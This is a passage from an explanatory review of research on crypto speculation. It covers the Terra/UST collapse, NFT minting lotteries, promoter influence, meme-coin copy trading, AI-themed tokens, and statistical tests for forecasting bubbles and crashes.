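Before the run, 109 wallets, each with more than 10 million UST, together held about 5 billion of the UST in Anchor. Liu and colleagues left out exchanges and other intermediaries, grouped the remaining wallets by their deposits on 6 May, and followed them for a week.

| UST in Anchor on 6 May | Average loss | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 million | 26% | Left earliest; almost everything out by the end of 12 May |
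| 1 million to 10 million | 32% | – |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 60% | Began almost two days later; about half still in on 12 May |
| Under 1,000 | 76% | Added money until 10 May; about 80% still in on 11 May |

Many small wallets also bought UST on 8 and 9 May, when its price seemed to be settling just below a dollar. Their owners may have expected another recovery, and they did especially badly.

The losses cover each wallet's UST, LUNA and several related tokens. Tokens that left a wallet are valued at their price when they left, so someone who sent UST to an exchange at 98 cents and sold it there at 40 cents would appear to have escaped. The figures also leave out bets against LUNA on centralized exchanges, so they may overstate some large traders' losses.

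Liu and colleagues measured a wallet's sophistication by how many centralized exchanges it had used, whether it had ever moved tokens to another blockchain, and how much it traded relative to its balance. Wallets that scored higher on any of these measures lost less, even compared with wallets of similar size. The largest wallets still lost about 45 percentage points less than the smallest after controlling for these measures and the wallet's age. However, someone who already had accounts on several exchanges could sell sooner without understanding Terra any better, so the measures partly capture how easily someone could sell.

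Older wallets lost more, except among the very largest. The owners of older wallets may have been more loyal to Terra, or they may have remembered that UST had recovered the year before.

### The rescue of May 2021

On 19 May 2021, after China announced a crackdown on crypto, LUNA fell from $16 to $4, which brought its total value close to that of UST. UST fell as much as 10% below a dollar. Large depositors withdrew from Anchor while small ones kept adding money, and both groups did the same a year later. In 2021, though, UST was back at $1 within days.

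Do Kwon, Terraform's co-founder, had arranged for a trading firm to buy large amounts of UST, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud*, but he credited the exchange mechanism. The firm was Jump Trading, which US regulators say bought a net 62 million UST over five days and got tokens from Terraform at a steep discount in return. Kwon privately told a former colleague that Terra might have failed without Jump, DL News reported from court documents.

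Terraform made nearly all the exchanges of UST for LUNA during the scare and presumably kept the LUNA, which limited the dilution. Both kinds of support were affordable because only 2 to 2.5 billion UST existed at the time. By May 2022 the UST market was about nine times as large, and traders knew that it far exceeded the reserves.

The public blockchain showed that four wallets had bought 135 million UST during the scare, but not who had agreed to buy it or why. Depositors returned to Anchor once the price recovered. If they had known about the agreement, they might have concluded that UST needed someone to rescue it, and that the rescuer would need more money as UST grew.

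Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud in August 2025 and admitted in court that he had hidden the trading firm's role, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Rise and Fall of Do Kwon and the UST Stablecoin* (2025). He received a 15-year prison sentence that December.

### Did someone attack Terra?

Liu and colleagues doubt the popular explanation that one large trader caused the crash by breaking UST's link to the dollar on purpose. Terra was already weakening in April, other large wallets began to leave on the same day as the first two, and Wallet B sold only after the price had started to drop. Wallet A's withdrawals were also small relative to the amount of UST outstanding. This evidence doesn't rule out that someone used inside information or profited from pushing the price down.

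Snyder's complaint alleges that the trading firm Jane Street traded on confidential information, obtained through an employee who had been an intern at Terraform, when it sold its UST on 7 May just before the crash. Jane Street replied that its largest sale, of 85 million UST, came ten minutes after the information was visible to the market, according to DL News' *Jane Street dismisses insider trading allegations over role in $40bn Terra collapse*. It also said it began betting against the tokens on 8 May, before it allegedly heard about a possible rescue.

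The 85 million matches Wallet A's sale on Curve, and the timing supports Jane Street's account of that trade. But Wallet A had started withdrawing almost 17 hours before Terraform took its UST out of the Curve pool. The owner could have had a tip or been worried about Anchor, and the blockchain can't show which. The case was still in dispute in June 2026, when Snyder urged the court not to dismiss it (Price, 2026, *Jane Street Used Tips To Dodge Losses, Terraform Says*).

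Jump faces a separate $4 billion suit from the administrator (Bloomberg Law, *Jump Trading Faces $4 Billion Terraform Administrator Suit*, 2025). A court has also ruled that it must face most of the claims in a proposed class action by investors (Law360, *Jump Trading Must Face Terraform Stablecoin Fraud Claims*), but that ruling doesn't establish that Jump is liable. Even if either firm broke the law, Terra could still have been fragile enough to fail without that misconduct.

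### Did the public ledger make things worse?

In 2023, Liu and colleagues concluded that the blockchain sped up the run because investors could watch one another leave. This is plausible, since other large holders can see a withdrawal of 85 million UST within seconds, which gives them a reason to hurry. But Liu and colleagues had no similar run without a public ledger for comparison, and everyone could also see the price falling. In the abstract of a later version, they left out the claim about speed and emphasized that transparency can widen the gap between sophisticated and unsophisticated investors.

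There is better evidence that transparency failed to protect small holders, because losses differed so much by size. Watching the ledger takes about the same effort for everyone. Someone who lost 76% of a $500 deposit in Anchor lost $380, hardly enough to justify monitoring withdrawals through the night, while the owner of 10 million UST could hire someone to do it.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in people's ability to process public information. Terraform's deception complicates this explanation. The company hid the rescue, and prosecutors say Kwon's team also copied payments from Chai, a Korean payment app, onto the blockchain to make it look as though Terra had processed them. These entries could have misled a careful reader of the ledger. Still, the falling reserve and the cost of the subsidy were public, and large holders seem to have acted on such warnings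 sooner.

### Which theories fit?

Terra best fits theories of coordination, in which the safest choice depends on what others will do, and weak finances make it easier for a public event to start a run. For example, Wallet B's owner moved its UST to where it could be sold quickly, then waited until others sold. This also resembles Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory of riding a bubble, in which informed traders stay in until they think enough others are about to leave. But the blockchain doesn't show whether large depositors had thought UST was unsafe and stayed for the 19.5% interest, or had trusted it until May.

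The credit theory explains how the danger grew while UST stayed near a dollar. Anchor also relaxed its lending terms during the boom, as Minsky would have predicted, raising the maximum loan against LUNA from 50% of the collateral's value to 60% in July 2021 and 80% in February 2022. However, Liu and colleagues did not measure how much of the crash came from forced sales by borrowers, so withdrawals by worried depositors may have mattered much more.

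Small holders bought UST while it was falling. They seem to have expected it to return to $1, as it had in 2021. Simple extrapolation from the falling price does not explain their purchases.

All these forces acted in the same week, so we can't tell from one collapse how much each contributed. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the run was inevitable, and a larger reserve or an earlier cut in Anchor's rate might have prevented it. To estimate how often such subsidies end in a run, researchers would also have to study schemes that cut their subsidies in time.

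## How did enthusiasm spread, and who profited from it?

Terra's small holders may have kept buying because UST had recovered once before, but trading records alone rarely show whether an earlier experience caused a purchase. Someone who made money on one NFT and then bought five more may have been encouraged by the gain, or may have been a keen and skillful trader all along. Many NFT collections randomly assigned NFTs to their first buyers, so researchers can separate the two explanations.

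### A lottery among buyers

A typical collection contained several thousand pictures on one theme, such as cartoon ducks. Buyers in the first sale, known as minting, paid a fixed price for a random picture, which they usually couldn't see until the sale was over. Some pictures had unusual features that made them more valuable. *Personal Experience Effects across Markets* (Sun, 2023) studied 4,846 such collections and the later trades of about a million wallets that bought from them.

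Sun scored each picture by the rarity of its features. In a collection of 10,000, a feature found in 100 pictures adds 10,000/100 = 100 points, and one found in half of them adds 2. Sun counted the highest-scoring tenth of each collection as rare. Earlier research found that the median price of the rarest tenth was 195% higher than that of the rest.

Someone who buys ten pictures is more likely to get a rare one than someone who buys one, so Sun compared wallets that bought the same number of pictures from the same collection in the same month. Within each group, only chance decided who got a rare picture. Skilled and unskilled traders should be equally common among the lucky and the unlucky, so any later difference in behavior between the two must come from the draw. To guard against cheating, Sun dropped collections whose creators had bought some of the pictures themselves, and checked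 that early buyers had no better luck than late ones.

| Behavior in the following month | Effect of getting a rare picture |
|---|---|
| Buying in another first sale | +0.21 percentage points |
| Spending on first sales | +1.6% |
| Buying NFTs from other owners | +2.3% |
| Selling NFTs, leaving out the one just received | +1.3% |
| Making a profit on resale trades | No clear change |
| Trading other crypto assets | No clear change |
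| Buying lottery-like coins | +0.5% |
| Bids in the same collection, if it was bubble-like | +25% |

Lucky buyers put more money into lottery-like coins, those whose best daily return in the previous month ranked in the top tenth of all coins, but they didn't trade more crypto overall. Their luck therefore seems to have encouraged them mainly to buy assets that also offered a small chance of a huge gain.

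Most of the effects are small. Even if lucky buyers made half of all resale purchases, a 2.3% increase would add only about 1% to the total. The percentages are also rough, because Sun used the logarithm of one plus each wallet's spending, and many wallets spent nothing. If one extra wallet in 200 went from spending nothing to $100, the calculation would give the same 2.3%.

However, the comparison may understate how much gains encourage people. Resale prices averaged about ten times the first-sale price, so many unlucky buyers had also made large gains, and the difference between lucky and unlucky buyers excludes any encouragement that both groups shared.

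The 25% increase in bids is much larger but rests on just 2,262 observations, all from February 2022 or later, when the boom was well advanced. It applies only to bubble-like collections, whose prices had more than doubled in a month and then fallen by over 40% in the next. In other collections, lucky buyers bid about 10% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison also includes only people who bid. If a lucky draw persuaded some people to start bidding, the lucky and unlucky bidders were no longer comparable, even though the original lottery was random.

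Sun also found that lucky buyers were more likely to be net buyers of the same collection when its bubble began, but only by 0.05 percentage points. This supports the idea that good experiences feed a bubble, although it leaves most of the buying unexplained.

Sun explains the results with a simple model of learning, in which people repeat whatever has worked for them:

new value of buying = old value + α × (actual result − expected result)

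If α is 0.1, a buyer who expected a 50% return and made 150% will now expect 60% from buying. A fully rational buyer would know that a lucky draw is no evidence about the next one. Learning from returns in this way is close to extrapolation, except that people respond to their own gains rather than the market's.

A lucky buyer is also richer, which might explain the extra purchases. Sun argues against this explanation, noting that spending on later first sales rose among people who kept their new NFTs but not among those who sold them. However, people chose whether to sell after learning what they had received, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The effect on resale purchases was, if anything, larger among those who sold. Extra wealth may therefore explain part of the increase.

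The effect seems to fade with experience. Among wallets that had never received a rare picture, a lucky draw raised resale purchases by 2.7%. The estimate was 0.8% for wallets that had received one to five, and slightly negative for those that had received more. But these last two groups were much smaller, and their estimates are too imprecise to rule out the same effect as in the first group. The paper is a preliminary draft from September 2023, and no later version seems to have appeared.

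### News, promoters and newcomers

No lottery decided who read an article about NFTs or followed a promoter, so the evidence on these influences consists of correlations.

White, Wilkoff and Yildiz (2022), in *The role of the media in speculative markets*, matched almost 26,000 news articles to 7.6 million NFT trades. They rated 41% of the articles as positive, 50% neutral and 9% negative. The number of articles rose from about 200 in the last quarter of 2020 to nearly 12,000 a year later, and the number of wallets buying NFTs rose from about 4,000 in 2019 to over 774,000 in 2021.

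To find out which came first, they used equations of the form

trading today = constant + effect of recent trading + effect of recent news + error

and similar ones with news on the left. If recent news improves the forecast after allowing for recent trading, economists say that news "Granger-causes" trading. The term is misleading, since something else, such as a celebrity's purchase, could produce an article one day and more trading the next. News did predict more trading, more first-sale purchases and more new participants over the following week. Trading and new participants also predicted more news, while returns did not.

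White and colleagues found that volatility fell after news coverage of NFTs, and sellers' returns were lower the next day. They reasoned that hype would have raised both, so they concluded that the coverage mostly informed buyers about the risks.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Sellers' returns depend on when they bought, so returns would fall if news prompted more sales by recent buyers, even if nobody had learned anything. White and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how the new buyers fared, so we can't tell from their study whether the news helped them. The finding that news came before a rise in participation is more secure.

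Promoters, both paid and unpaid, have a worse record. ProMarket's *Crypto Influencers Give Poor Investment Advice and the SEC Is Taking Notice* (2023) describes a study of about 36,000 tweets by 180 prominent promoters, covering over 1,600 crypto assets in the two years to December 2022. Most of the tweets recommended buying or holding. Prices rose at first, but the gains soon faded. Ken Merkley, one of the researchers, told the Kelley School of Business that returns later turned negative, and that the pattern was strongest for self-described experts with many followers.

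Merkley called this consistent with a pump-and-dump scheme, in which promoters buy an asset, talk up its price and sell it to their followers. We can't tell from prices alone whether the promoters sold. They may instead have honestly recommended coins that were already fashionable and about to fall. In interviews for *Credibility Matters* (2026), promoters admitted that they could move the prices of small tokens, and some said they now refused payment for recommending them. Promoters who agree to such interviews may be more scrupulous than most.

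Fake accounts are another warning sign. Blockworks' *Crypto returns are worse if Twitter bots drive engagement* reports on a Yale study of over a million tweets about 48 cryptocurrencies. Cryptocurrencies with more posts from bots tended to have lower long-run returns. The bots may have led buyers to overpay, or the weakest projects may have been the most likely to use them.

Auer and colleagues' study of exchange apps suggests that rising prices also attract people without help from promoters. Buying coins after their prices had risen was often a poor strategy. Coins with striking price rises did substantially worse over the next month than coins with striking falls, according to the University of Liverpool article *Cryptocurrencies: how the fear of missing out drives poor investment decisions*.

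In the bubble-like collections in Sun's data, a lucky draw raised later purchases by about 0.19% for new wallets and 0.07% for older ones. But new wallets bought less than older ones overall, so the larger effect on them doesn't show that newcomers drove the bubble. The number of new wallets in first sales dropped by more than half after July 2022, as NFT prices collapsed. Sun suggests that a shortage of new buyers may have ended the boom, but falling prices could equally have put newcomers off.

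Some of the new wallets may also have belonged to experienced users. Sun looked for wallets that sent money to the same customer's account at an exchange and found that only 1,073 of the million wallets had a shared owner. This test would miss anyone who used a different exchange account for each wallet.

### Did experienced traders pick better?

*Investor Experience Matters* (Oh, Rosen and Zhang, 2022) compared trades in 692 NFT collections from April to September 2021. The paper classed a wallet as experienced if it had bought in at least 6 first sales and traded in at least 11 collections. About 12,000 of more than 300,000 wallets qualified. Among trades with similar holding periods, experienced wallets earned about 10 percentage points more per trade than other wallets, before fees. The paper interprets this as evidence of skill.

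However, they classified wallets by their activity over the whole period, so early success could have led people to become experienced. Someone who kept trading after their first trades went well would count as experienced, while someone who lost money and quit would not.

The later version of the paper, *Digital Veblen Goods* (Oh, Rosen and Zhang, 2023), corrects this. It classifies each wallet using only its earlier trades, deducts fees and extends the data to March 2022. It focuses on the most active traders, the 2.4% of wallets that had made about half of all transactions by the end of the period. Their trades earned 12.8 percentage points more than other trades that began and ended on the same dates.

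Frequent traders' advantage came almost entirely from buying more often in first sales. NFTs bought in a first sale and later sold returned 195% after fees, compared with 38% for those bought from another owner. Once Oh and colleagues allowed for this difference, the advantage disappeared. Within first sales, frequent traders did 2.5 points worse than other buyers because they paid higher transaction fees. On the resale market they did 5.5 points better, apparently because they got better prices rather than chose better collections.

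Why would creators sell so cheaply? Oh and colleagues argue that people want an NFT partly because others want it, as with a fashionable nightclub. In their model, a buyer's gain is

q + ρ × n − p

where q is what the NFT is worth to him if nobody else wants it, n is the share of potential buyers who want it, ρ is how much he cares about its popularity, and p is the price. Suppose q is $20, ρ is $60 and the price is $50. If everyone wants the NFT, it is worth $80 and each successful buyer gains $30. If nobody else does, it is worth $20 and a buyer loses $30.

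Buyers therefore either all join in or all stay away. If the creator charged $79, a slight doubt about the collection's popularity would be enough to keep everyone out. A lower price is safer, and it leaves a profit for anyone who can buy at $50 and resell at $80. As the model predicts, most collections either sold out or sold less than a fifth of their pictures.

Frequent traders tended to wait until a first sale was close to selling out, when there was less risk of buying an NFT that nobody else wanted. Of the first-sale NFTs they resold, 41.5% were resold within a day, compared with 28.8% for other traders. Oh and colleagues found no sign that special access or private information explained the frequent traders' returns, so diligence and speed may be enough to explain them.

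These profits came from later buyers, because the NFTs in the study paid no income. In the 2022 draft, realized profits totaled over 400,000 ether before fees, or $1.2 billion at $3,000 per ether. The data in both versions end before the crash of mid-2022, so they do not show how much the last owners lost. The section "Can a crash be forecast from these records?" covers whether the owners of successful wallets sold in time.

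### Following the winners in meme coins

Anyone can now try to copy successful wallets automatically. Pump.fun, the largest site for launching meme coins on the Solana blockchain, shows each coin's trades and marks its creator's wallet. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) describes how tracking sites such as GMGN rank "opinion leader" wallets by their returns or number of trades and let customers copy them. A leader may have just been lucky. The copier also buys after the leader, usually at a higher price, and may provide the demand that lets the leader sell.

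In *Retrospective Analysis of Team-Following Trading Profitability in Pump.fun Meme Coins*, Gafarov (2026) tested a similar strategy. He looked for groups of wallets that had funded one another and launched several coins, then simulated a trader who started with one SOL, Solana's currency, and bought each group's new coins. He did this for ten separate periods between April 2024 and September 2026.

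Assuming he knew in advance which groups to follow and the best level at which to sell, the trader finished with more than one SOL in all eight periods that had a suitable group. His best result was 11.32 SOL. But coins he had not managed to sell at that level made up between 17% and 94% of his final wealth. Counting only cash, he came out ahead in five of the eight periods.

When Gafarov identified groups from their earlier launches, 9 of 19 became recognizable only after their last launch, too late for a trader to follow them. The other 10 still produced gains on paper, and 7 produced a gain in cash. The trades were hypothetical, and even this test used some funding links that a trader could not have known at the time.

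The creators and their associates have a clearer advantage. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* describes how manipulators first make a coin look popular and then cash out through pump-and-dump schemes or rug pulls. Li, Shin and Wang, whom Gafarov cites, found evidence consistent with organized pumps moving money from outsiders to insiders. However, there seem to be no good estimates of how meme-coin profits and losses were divided among all wallets, so individual schemes show who could gain at whose expense but not how common each outcome was.

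### Tokens that rose on AI news

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *The Influence of ChatGPT on Artificial Intelligence Related Crypto Assets* (Saggu and Ante, 2023) estimates that the release raised the returns of AI-themed tokens by 10.7% to 15.6% over one month and by 35.5% to 41.3% over two, although the tokens had no direct connection with ChatGPT. Saggu and Ante used a weighted group of other crypto assets to estimate how the tokens would have performed without the release.

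This is better evidence of cause than comparing prices before and after, because it removes movements common to the crypto market. It still assumes that nothing else affected AI tokens in particular, which is harder to believe over two months. *The ChatGPT effect on AI-themed cryptocurrencies* (Ante and Demir, 2024) used a different method and found unexplained gains of up to 41% in two weeks, with 90% of the tokens rising more than expected. But its sample contained only 15 tokens, according to *The Rise of ChatGPT* (Blockchain Research Lab, 2023).

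ChatGPT's success brought customers to OpenAI, but the tokens gave no claim on OpenAI's profits. Buyers may have hoped that interest in AI would also bring customers to the token projects, some of which offered computing power or data, and raise their earnings. Saggu and Ante found that Google searches for AI helped explain the tokens' prices after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that attention mattered. But people also search for an industry when they think its prospects have improved, so the finding doesn't prove that buyers ignored earnings.

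Blockchain Research Lab's *The ChatGPT Effect* (2023) suggests that institutions could buy the few AI-related shares available. Small investors may have turned to tokens as the easiest way to bet on AI. Researchers could test this idea with wallet records, but these studies mostly relied on prices.

Two other studies seem to conflict on how sensibly people traded. Ballis and Anastasiou (2023), in *Testing for Herding in Artificial Intelligence–Themed Cryptocurrencies Following the Launch of ChatGPT*, concluded from daily data that investors imitated one another when prices fell between November 2022 and February 2023. Almeida and Gonçalves (2024), in *AI-related Cryptocurrencies Efficiency*, found that tokens linked to generative AI were priced efficiently, while those linked to cybersecurity and distributed computing were not. "Efficient" here means that past returns were of little help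 in predicting later ones, which could be true even of a token with no earnings.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that an instrument tied to an actual AI company, OpenAI, and priced in a stablecoin fell by 5.0% around the release of Kimi K3, a rival model. Shares in Zhipu AI, another developer, fell by 35.1%. Buyers may have expected stronger competition to reduce the companies' profits. But chip shares were also being revalued and the US–Iran war had escalated again, so the release may not have caused all of the decline.

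There is much less research on the AI-agent tokens of 2024–25, whose issuers promised programs that would trade, post or do other tasks on their own. The gains after ChatGPT's release don't show what drove that later boom. A good test would compare each token's price with the fees its program earned from customers, excluding fees from trading the token itself, which rise with speculation.

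## Can a crash be forecast from these records?

Wallet records help somewhat in judging which NFT collections will crash after a steep rise, but they haven't been shown to predict when a whole market will fall. Barbon and Ranaldo ran the most direct test, checking whether data on individual traders improved on forecasts from prices and trading volume. Methods that use prices alone can pick out periods of accelerating growth, but the dates they give for those periods vary from study to study, and they can't be used to distinguish a bubble from a fast-growing business.

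### Which NFT run-ups crashed?

Barbon and Ranaldo studied OpenSea's 1,000 largest NFT collections by trading volume. Their data run from January 2021 to September 2022 and cover about 15 million trades by 1.3 million wallets. They counted a run-up when a collection's average sale price at least doubled within 24 hours, and a crash when it then fell by more than 40% over the next day. They found 1,017 run-ups, and about 52% were followed by a crash.

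The researchers ranked NFT collections by lifetime trading volume, which nobody could have known in advance. Collections that had one boom and then little trading are less likely to be in the sample, so the crash rate for all NFTs may have been higher than the rate in the sample.

To see which run-ups were riskier, they fitted an equation of the form

chance of a crash = constant + b₁ × acceleration + b₂ × volatility + …

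using only information available when the price had just doubled. The table converts their estimates into examples. Each row holds the other measures fixed.

| Measure | Example of a change | Effect on the chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration: the part of the day's gain that came in the last 12 hours | 50 percentage points more | +8 points |
| Volatility: standard deviation of hourly returns | 10 percentage points higher | +2 points |
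| Wash trading in the collection so far | From none to 10 ether | +15 points |
| Skilled wallets as a share of active wallets | 10 percentage points higher | −4 points |
| Turnover: sales relative to the number of NFTs | – | Lower |
| Ownership spread: change in the number of owners per NFT | – | No clear effect |

There is no example for turnover because the paper describes it as a ratio in one place and a percentage in another. The examples can't be used to rank the measures, since a 50-point change in acceleration may be much more common than a 10-point change in skilled wallets. But acceleration clearly matters most among the price and volume measures. It explained 16% of the variation in crashes on its own, and adding volatility, turnover and the collection's age raised this only to 21%.

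The wash-trading result is harder to interpret. Wash trades made up only 0.35% of the value traded in this sample. The measure also adds up all wash trades since the collection began, so it partly reflects how long and how heavily people had traded the collection. Older collections were more likely to crash in the equation without wallet data, but this effect disappeared once the wallet measures were included. Oh found only slightly lower returns after wash trading, so fake volume may be a warning sign without being a cause.

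### Why did heavy trading predict fewer crashes?

Barbon and Ranaldo found that run-ups with heavier trading were less prone to crash, even though disagreement and extrapolation theories both associate bubbles with heavy trading. They suggest that high turnover means ownership is less concentrated among optimists, and that owners can sell more easily without forcing the price down. The second reason is plausible, but the first is hard to reconcile with the Scheinkman and Xiong model they cite for it, in which more trading goes with a larger bubble.

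A simpler explanation may be that the average sale price depends on which pictures happen to sell. In more than half of the hours in the data, a collection had no sales. Suppose ordinary pictures in a collection sell for 1 ether, and then a rare one sells for 3 ether as the only sale in its hour. The average price has tripled. When the next ordinary picture sells for 1 ether, the average falls by 67%, which counts as a crash although no picture has lost value. This is less likely when many pictures sell every hour, so high turnover would predict fewer crashes. False run-ups of this kind would also tend to be sudden, which could explain part of the effect of acceleration.

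Changes in the mix of sales can't account for all the crashes, since the average run-up involved 1,300 wallets and $1.5 million of trading. But a run-up needed only 10 ether of trading over two days to qualify, and the median price fell steeply within a few hours of the doubling. Repeating the analysis with the lowest asking price, which is also in the data, would show how much the mix matters.

### How much did wallet data help?

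Adding data on skilled wallets, ownership spread and wash trading raised the share of variation explained from 21.1% to 23.9%. In an equation of this kind, that share equals the gap between the average forecast chance of a crash for run-ups that crashed and the average for those that didn't. Without wallet data, those averages were about 62% and 41%. With wallet data, they were about 63% and 40%, so prices and volume accounted for most of the gap.

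These figures come from the same run-ups that Barbon and Ranaldo used to fit the equation. They also fitted the equation to 478 run-ups from 2021 and tested it on 539 from 2022. They simulated putting 1 ether into each collection an hour after its price doubled and selling 23 hours later. The table groups the profits, in ether, by whether the predicted crash risk was below or above the 2021 median.

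| Data used for the forecast | Lower-risk run-ups | Higher-risk run-ups | All run-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and volume | +19 | −133 | −114 |
| Prices, volume and wallets | +50 | −164 | −114 |

Both forecasts separated better run-ups from worse ones in a year whose data was not used to build them, and wallet data widened the difference. But returns after run-ups were very lopsided, so a few large gains could account for the extra 31 ether. The simulation also assumes that a trader can buy and sell at the collection's average price, but a real trader must choose a particular picture and find a buyer for it the next day. Traders also could not profit from the predicted crashes, because NFTs are so hard to sell short. Barbon and Ranaldo released the paper in March 2023, and no revised version seems to have appeared.

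The researchers called a wallet skilled if it had traded in at least five run-ups and had averaged a profit of more than 25% over its last five. Success persisted to some extent. An extra 10 percentage points of profit in one run-up was associated with about 2 extra points in another. Skilled wallets were also older and used DeFi more. They were more common in run-ups that didn't crash, perhaps because their owners recognized and avoided the worst collections. The paper doesn't claim that their presence prevented crashes.

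There is less evidence that the skilled wallets sold in time. In run-ups that crashed, they ranked only about 2 percentile points above the others for timing. The timing score is also the same for a sale three hours after the peak as for one three hours before it, so it doesn't show whether they sold before the fall. That makes it a poor test of the theory that informed traders ride a bubble and then sell before it bursts.

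The forecasts are also for individual collections. Neither the number of recent run-ups nor the share of them that had crashed helped predict the next crash, and a broad NFT index explained only about 3% of the average collection's daily price changes. A forecaster could use these results to compare two collections, but not to predict the 2022 collapse of the whole NFT market.

### More crashes without lower average returns

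Barbon and Ranaldo adapted their method from *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019), a study of stock-market industries. The earlier study measured time in months rather than hours, so its run-ups took up to two years, but both defined a crash as a 40% fall. In both studies, volatility and acceleration predicted crashes. Greenwood and colleagues found that a steep run-up made a crash more likely but did not predict unusually low returns on average.

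These two findings are compatible because some run-ups continue. Suppose industries have the following prospects over the next two years:

| | Chance of a 40% fall | Return if there is no crash | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary industry | 10% | +15% | 9.5% |
| Industry after a run-up | 50% | +59% | 9.5% |

Someone who sells after every run-up avoids many crashes but misses the large gains, and on average ends up no richer. The risk of a crash still matters to anyone who can't survive one, such as an investor who has borrowed heavily. It matters even more to a lender, who may lose money in a crash but gets only the agreed interest if the boom continues.

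This also explains how Fama could be right that run-ups don't offer easy profits while others are right to see danger in them. The full NFT sample shows a similar pattern, with a slightly positive average return after a run-up but a strongly negative median. Simulated trades on the 2022 run-ups did worse, losing about 21% on average.

### Testing for explosive prices

Most statistical studies of crypto bubbles use only prices. They start from the fact that a rational bubble must be expected to grow at the required rate of return, and they look for growth that feeds on the price level. The basic equation is

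price today = constant + δ × price yesterday + effect of recent changes + error

If δ is 1, the price follows a random walk, in which past rises don't make further rises more likely. If δ is above 1, the price is explosive. With a daily δ of 1.01, for example, a deviation doubles in about 70 days. The augmented Dickey–Fuller (ADF) statistic measures how far the estimate of δ is from 1, relative to its standard error:

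ADF = (estimated δ − 1) / standard error

A short bubble may not show up in a test of the whole price history, so researchers repeat the test over many periods and take the highest result. If ADF(s, t) is the statistic for the period from day s to day t, then

SADF = highest ADF(0, t) over all end dates t

GSADF = highest ADF(s, t) over all start dates s and end dates t

The SADF test works best for a single bubble and the GSADF test for several. Researchers date a bubble from the day the test statistic rises above a critical value to the day it falls back below. They get the critical values by simulating thousands of random walks.

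Wang, Horky and colleagues ran these tests on data up to January 2022 in *Bubbles all the way down?* (2022). SADF flagged 86% of days for an NFT index and 51% for a DeFi index, while GSADF flagged 73% and 56%. The NFT index tracks the prices of interchangeable tokens linked to games, virtual worlds and other NFT projects, not the prices of the pictures themselves.

For wrapped bitcoin, a token that tracks bitcoin's price on Ethereum, the reported shares are 97% and 82%. The first figure can't be right, because the paper reports 1,068 flagged days and the test could have flagged at most 1,027. The test needs 71 days of prices before it can produce a result.

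One of the researchers later extended the study to October 2025 in *Detecting Price Bubble Formation in NFT and DeFi Markets* (Baals, 2025). The paper reports only 41 bubble days for the NFT index under SADF, compared with 285 in the earlier study, although the new data cover five times as many days. At least 244 of the earlier bubble days therefore no longer counted. The later study used a different supplier of NFT index prices and a longer minimum test period. If choices like these can change whether most of 2021 counts as a bubble, the dates are too unreliable to trade on.

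Studies of other coins disagree too. *Collapsing bubbles in the prices of cryptocurrencies* (Bruno, 2025) found bubbles in bitcoin and ether but not in XRP, another large cryptocurrency. A 2018 study by Corbet, Lucey and Yarovaya, which Wang and colleagues cite, found no clear evidence of a persistent bubble in bitcoin or ether.

Some false alarms are inevitable. The test statistic for a pure random walk will exceed the usual 95% critical value on about 5% of days. Tests for neighboring days use nearly the same data, so these false alarms tend to come in clusters that look like real episodes.

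A more basic problem is that fundamental value can also be explosive. Suppose a company's profits grow by 3% a month and its shares always sell for 25 times profits. The share price also grows by 3% a month, so δ is 1.03 although there is no bubble. Wang and colleagues' method assumes that fundamentals are no more explosive than a random walk, and this assumption is least safe for a new technology whose sales are growing fast. Testing the ratio of price to profits would solve the problem in this example, but it would not help if investors had good reason to expect faster growth, because the price would then rise before profits did.

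We also can't safely infer that a token has intrinsic value because the test finds no bubble. Wang and colleagues suggest that the periods without bubbles show that NFTs and DeFi tokens have some intrinsic value, but the test would also find no bubble if people traded a worthless token at a steady price for months.

### Predicting the date of the crash

The log-periodic power law goes further and estimates when a bubble will end. It assumes that traders imitate one another, so that growth speeds up toward a critical date, T:

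expected log price at time t = A + B(T − t)^m + C(T − t)^m × cos[ω ln(T − t) − φ]

Here A is the log price expected at the critical date. In an upward bubble, B is negative and m lies between 0 and 1, so the second term makes the price rise faster and faster. If m is 0.5 and B is −0.1, the log price gains 0.5 between 100 and 25 days before the critical date, and another 0.5 in the last 25 days. The third term adds waves that get shorter as the date approaches. With ω at about 9, the time left until the critical date halves from one peak to the next, for example from 64 days to 32, 16 and then 8.

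Wang and colleagues found that this method identified much the same periods as SADF and GSADF, and Baals reports similar agreement for the strongest episodes. Wheatley and colleagues, who also valued bitcoin by its number of users, used the method to identify four bitcoin bubbles. But these methods all respond to accelerating prices, so their agreement is weak support for them. It shows that they detect the same booms, but doesn't show that they can predict when one will end.

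The equation has seven adjustable parameters, so it can fit many price histories that end in a crash. Wang and colleagues say that many studies have proved it can precisely identify when bubbles end. To rely on it, a forecaster would need to know how often it gave a critical date and no crash followed. A fair test would require publishing each predicted date in advance and counting the misses.

### The same test on bitcoin and AI shares

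*Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) applies the same test for explosive price growth to bitcoin, ether and 12 companies exposed to AI. Standard tests assume that the typical size of price shocks stays constant, so when shocks become larger, a few big rises can look like explosive growth. The paper's test allows that size to change over time, without assuming a particular pattern.

In practice, this mainly changes the thresholds. For a history of n prices, they mark the start of a bubble when their statistic exceeds log(n)/10 and its end when the statistic falls below log(n)/2. With 1,000 prices, these are about 0.69 and 3.45, while the standard procedure uses about 0.02 for both. They also require the statistic to stay above the starting threshold for two months, which filters out brief jumps but means nobody could confirm a bubble until two months after it began.

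For 2022 to 2026, the standard test flagged 11 of the 12 companies and the new one flagged six. In simulations with an actual bubble, the new test detected its start 66% to 83% of the time, depending on how volatility behaved, compared with 62% to 76% for the standard test. These are the main dates it produced:

| Asset | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin and ether | January 2021 | June 2021 |
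| Nvidia | November 2023 | September 2024 |
| TSMC | September 2025 | Unresolved when the data ended |
| Alphabet | October 2025 | Unresolved when the data ended |
| Micron | October 2025 | Unresolved when the data ended |
| Nasdaq index, 2020–26 | None found | – |

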